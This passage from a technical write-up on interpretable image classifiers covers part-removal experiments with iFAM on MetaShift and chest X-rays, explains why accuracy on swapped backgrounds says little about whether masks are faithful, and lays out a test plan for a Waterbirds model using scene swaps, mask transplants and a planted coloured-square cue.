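The experiments described so far alter the input image. With iFAM, researchers can also intervene on the mask, because its selector divides the visible region into parts that keep roughly the same meaning from image to image. Aniraj and colleagues removed one part at a time from the predictor's input, without retraining.

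On MetaShift, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, a version with eight parts learned one part that covered indoor objects, which are associated with cats in the training set. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%, while removing any other part lowered it or made no difference. On the chest X-rays, removing a part that mostly covered the centre of the chest, where drainage tubes often lie, raised the worst-group score from 65.9 to 67.3. The overall score fell from 92.1 to 90.6, so the part also carried useful evidence.

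iFAM blocks hidden patches completely, so these changes must come from the part's absence. Odd-looking input probably doesn't explain the gains, because it would normally lower accuracy. In the late-masking PDiscoFormer, the same procedure raised the MetaShift score by only 1.3 points and left the X-ray score at 48.1. One would expect this if the features of the remaining parts still contained information about the removed one.

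The repair is only partial. When Aniraj and colleagues also dropped individual patches that fitted their part poorly, the model reached 83.0% on MetaShift and 69.0 on the X-rays. But iFAM with four parts reaches 88.6% on MetaShift without any intervention, so the two steps together recover less than half of what the model lost by having too many parts. The result is stronger evidence that the indoor part influenced decisions than that removing parts is a good way to correct a model.

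### Why accuracy on swapped backgrounds isn't enough

Formby and colleagues and Aniraj and colleagues also report accuracy on pictures with swapped backgrounds, but this is an average over many pictures. Suppose a two-class model relies only on the bird in 80% of pictures and only on the background in the other 20%, and half the test backgrounds are misleading. The model is right on all of the first group and half of the second, so its accuracy is 90%. A mask that always showed the bird would still be wrong for 20% of the pictures, and we couldn't tell which ones from the accuracy.

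Accuracy also measures only whether labels are correct, but a mask should explain wrong labels too. The selector computes a new mask for every swapped picture, so a correct label with the forest background doesn't confirm the mask computed for the lake background. To test that mask, the experimenter has to keep its visible region unchanged and put many different scenes around it.

### A test plan for a Waterbirds model

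Suppose a model with a built-in mask was trained on Waterbirds-95%. The tester picks 400 test pictures, 100 from each combination of bird and background, including those the model gets wrong. For each picture, they prepare 60 new scenes, 30 of land and 30 of water, from photographs outside the training set. They set the pass marks before running the test.

For the planted cue, the tester trains two more copies of the model on pictures with a small coloured square in one corner. The square's colour always matches the label in one copy's training set and is random in the other's. The tester then changes the colour and records the predicted label to check that the first copy relies on the square and the second ignores it. If not, the tester has to make the cue stronger before the test is informative.

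| Experiment | Counts for the mask | Counts against the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Put new scenes in the hidden area and keep the original mask | The label survives all 60 scenes | The label follows the scene, so hidden pixels leak through |
| Put in the same scenes and let the selector run again | The mask and the label both stay | The mask moves or the label changes, so hidden content affects the selection |
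| Replace the visible content with content typical of the other class and keep the original mask | The label changes | The label stays, so hidden evidence or the mask's shape is enough for it |
| Apply masks from both classes to the same pictures | The label doesn't depend on which class the mask came from | The label follows the mask's original class |
| Compare the two copies trained with coloured squares | The mask shows the square only in the copy that relies on it | The mask omits the square in that copy, or shows it equally often in both |

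The third experiment needs two controls. Replacing the visible content with more of the same kind, such as another mallard, should leave the label unchanged, and an equally large change in the hidden area should have much less effect. If the first control fails, the editing is at fault and the result isn't evidence for or against causal use. For a model with a hard early mask, the first experiment only tests the software, because the label can't change if the code is correct.

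Which tests fail indicates what is wrong. If the classifier still predicts "mallard" when the bird is placed in every new scene and when a woodpecker replaces it in the original scene, and the mask transplants show no effect of shape, the lake is probably a second sufficient region, so the mask is correct but incomplete. If the label follows the transplanted masks, the visible content can't be the whole explanation, even if the mask covers the bird well.

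A mask that highlights the lake instead of the bird can pass all of these tests. The label would stay the same if a different bird appeared in the image and would change if forest replaced the water. The mask would be faithful, but the classifier would need retraining because it relies on the background to classify the bird.
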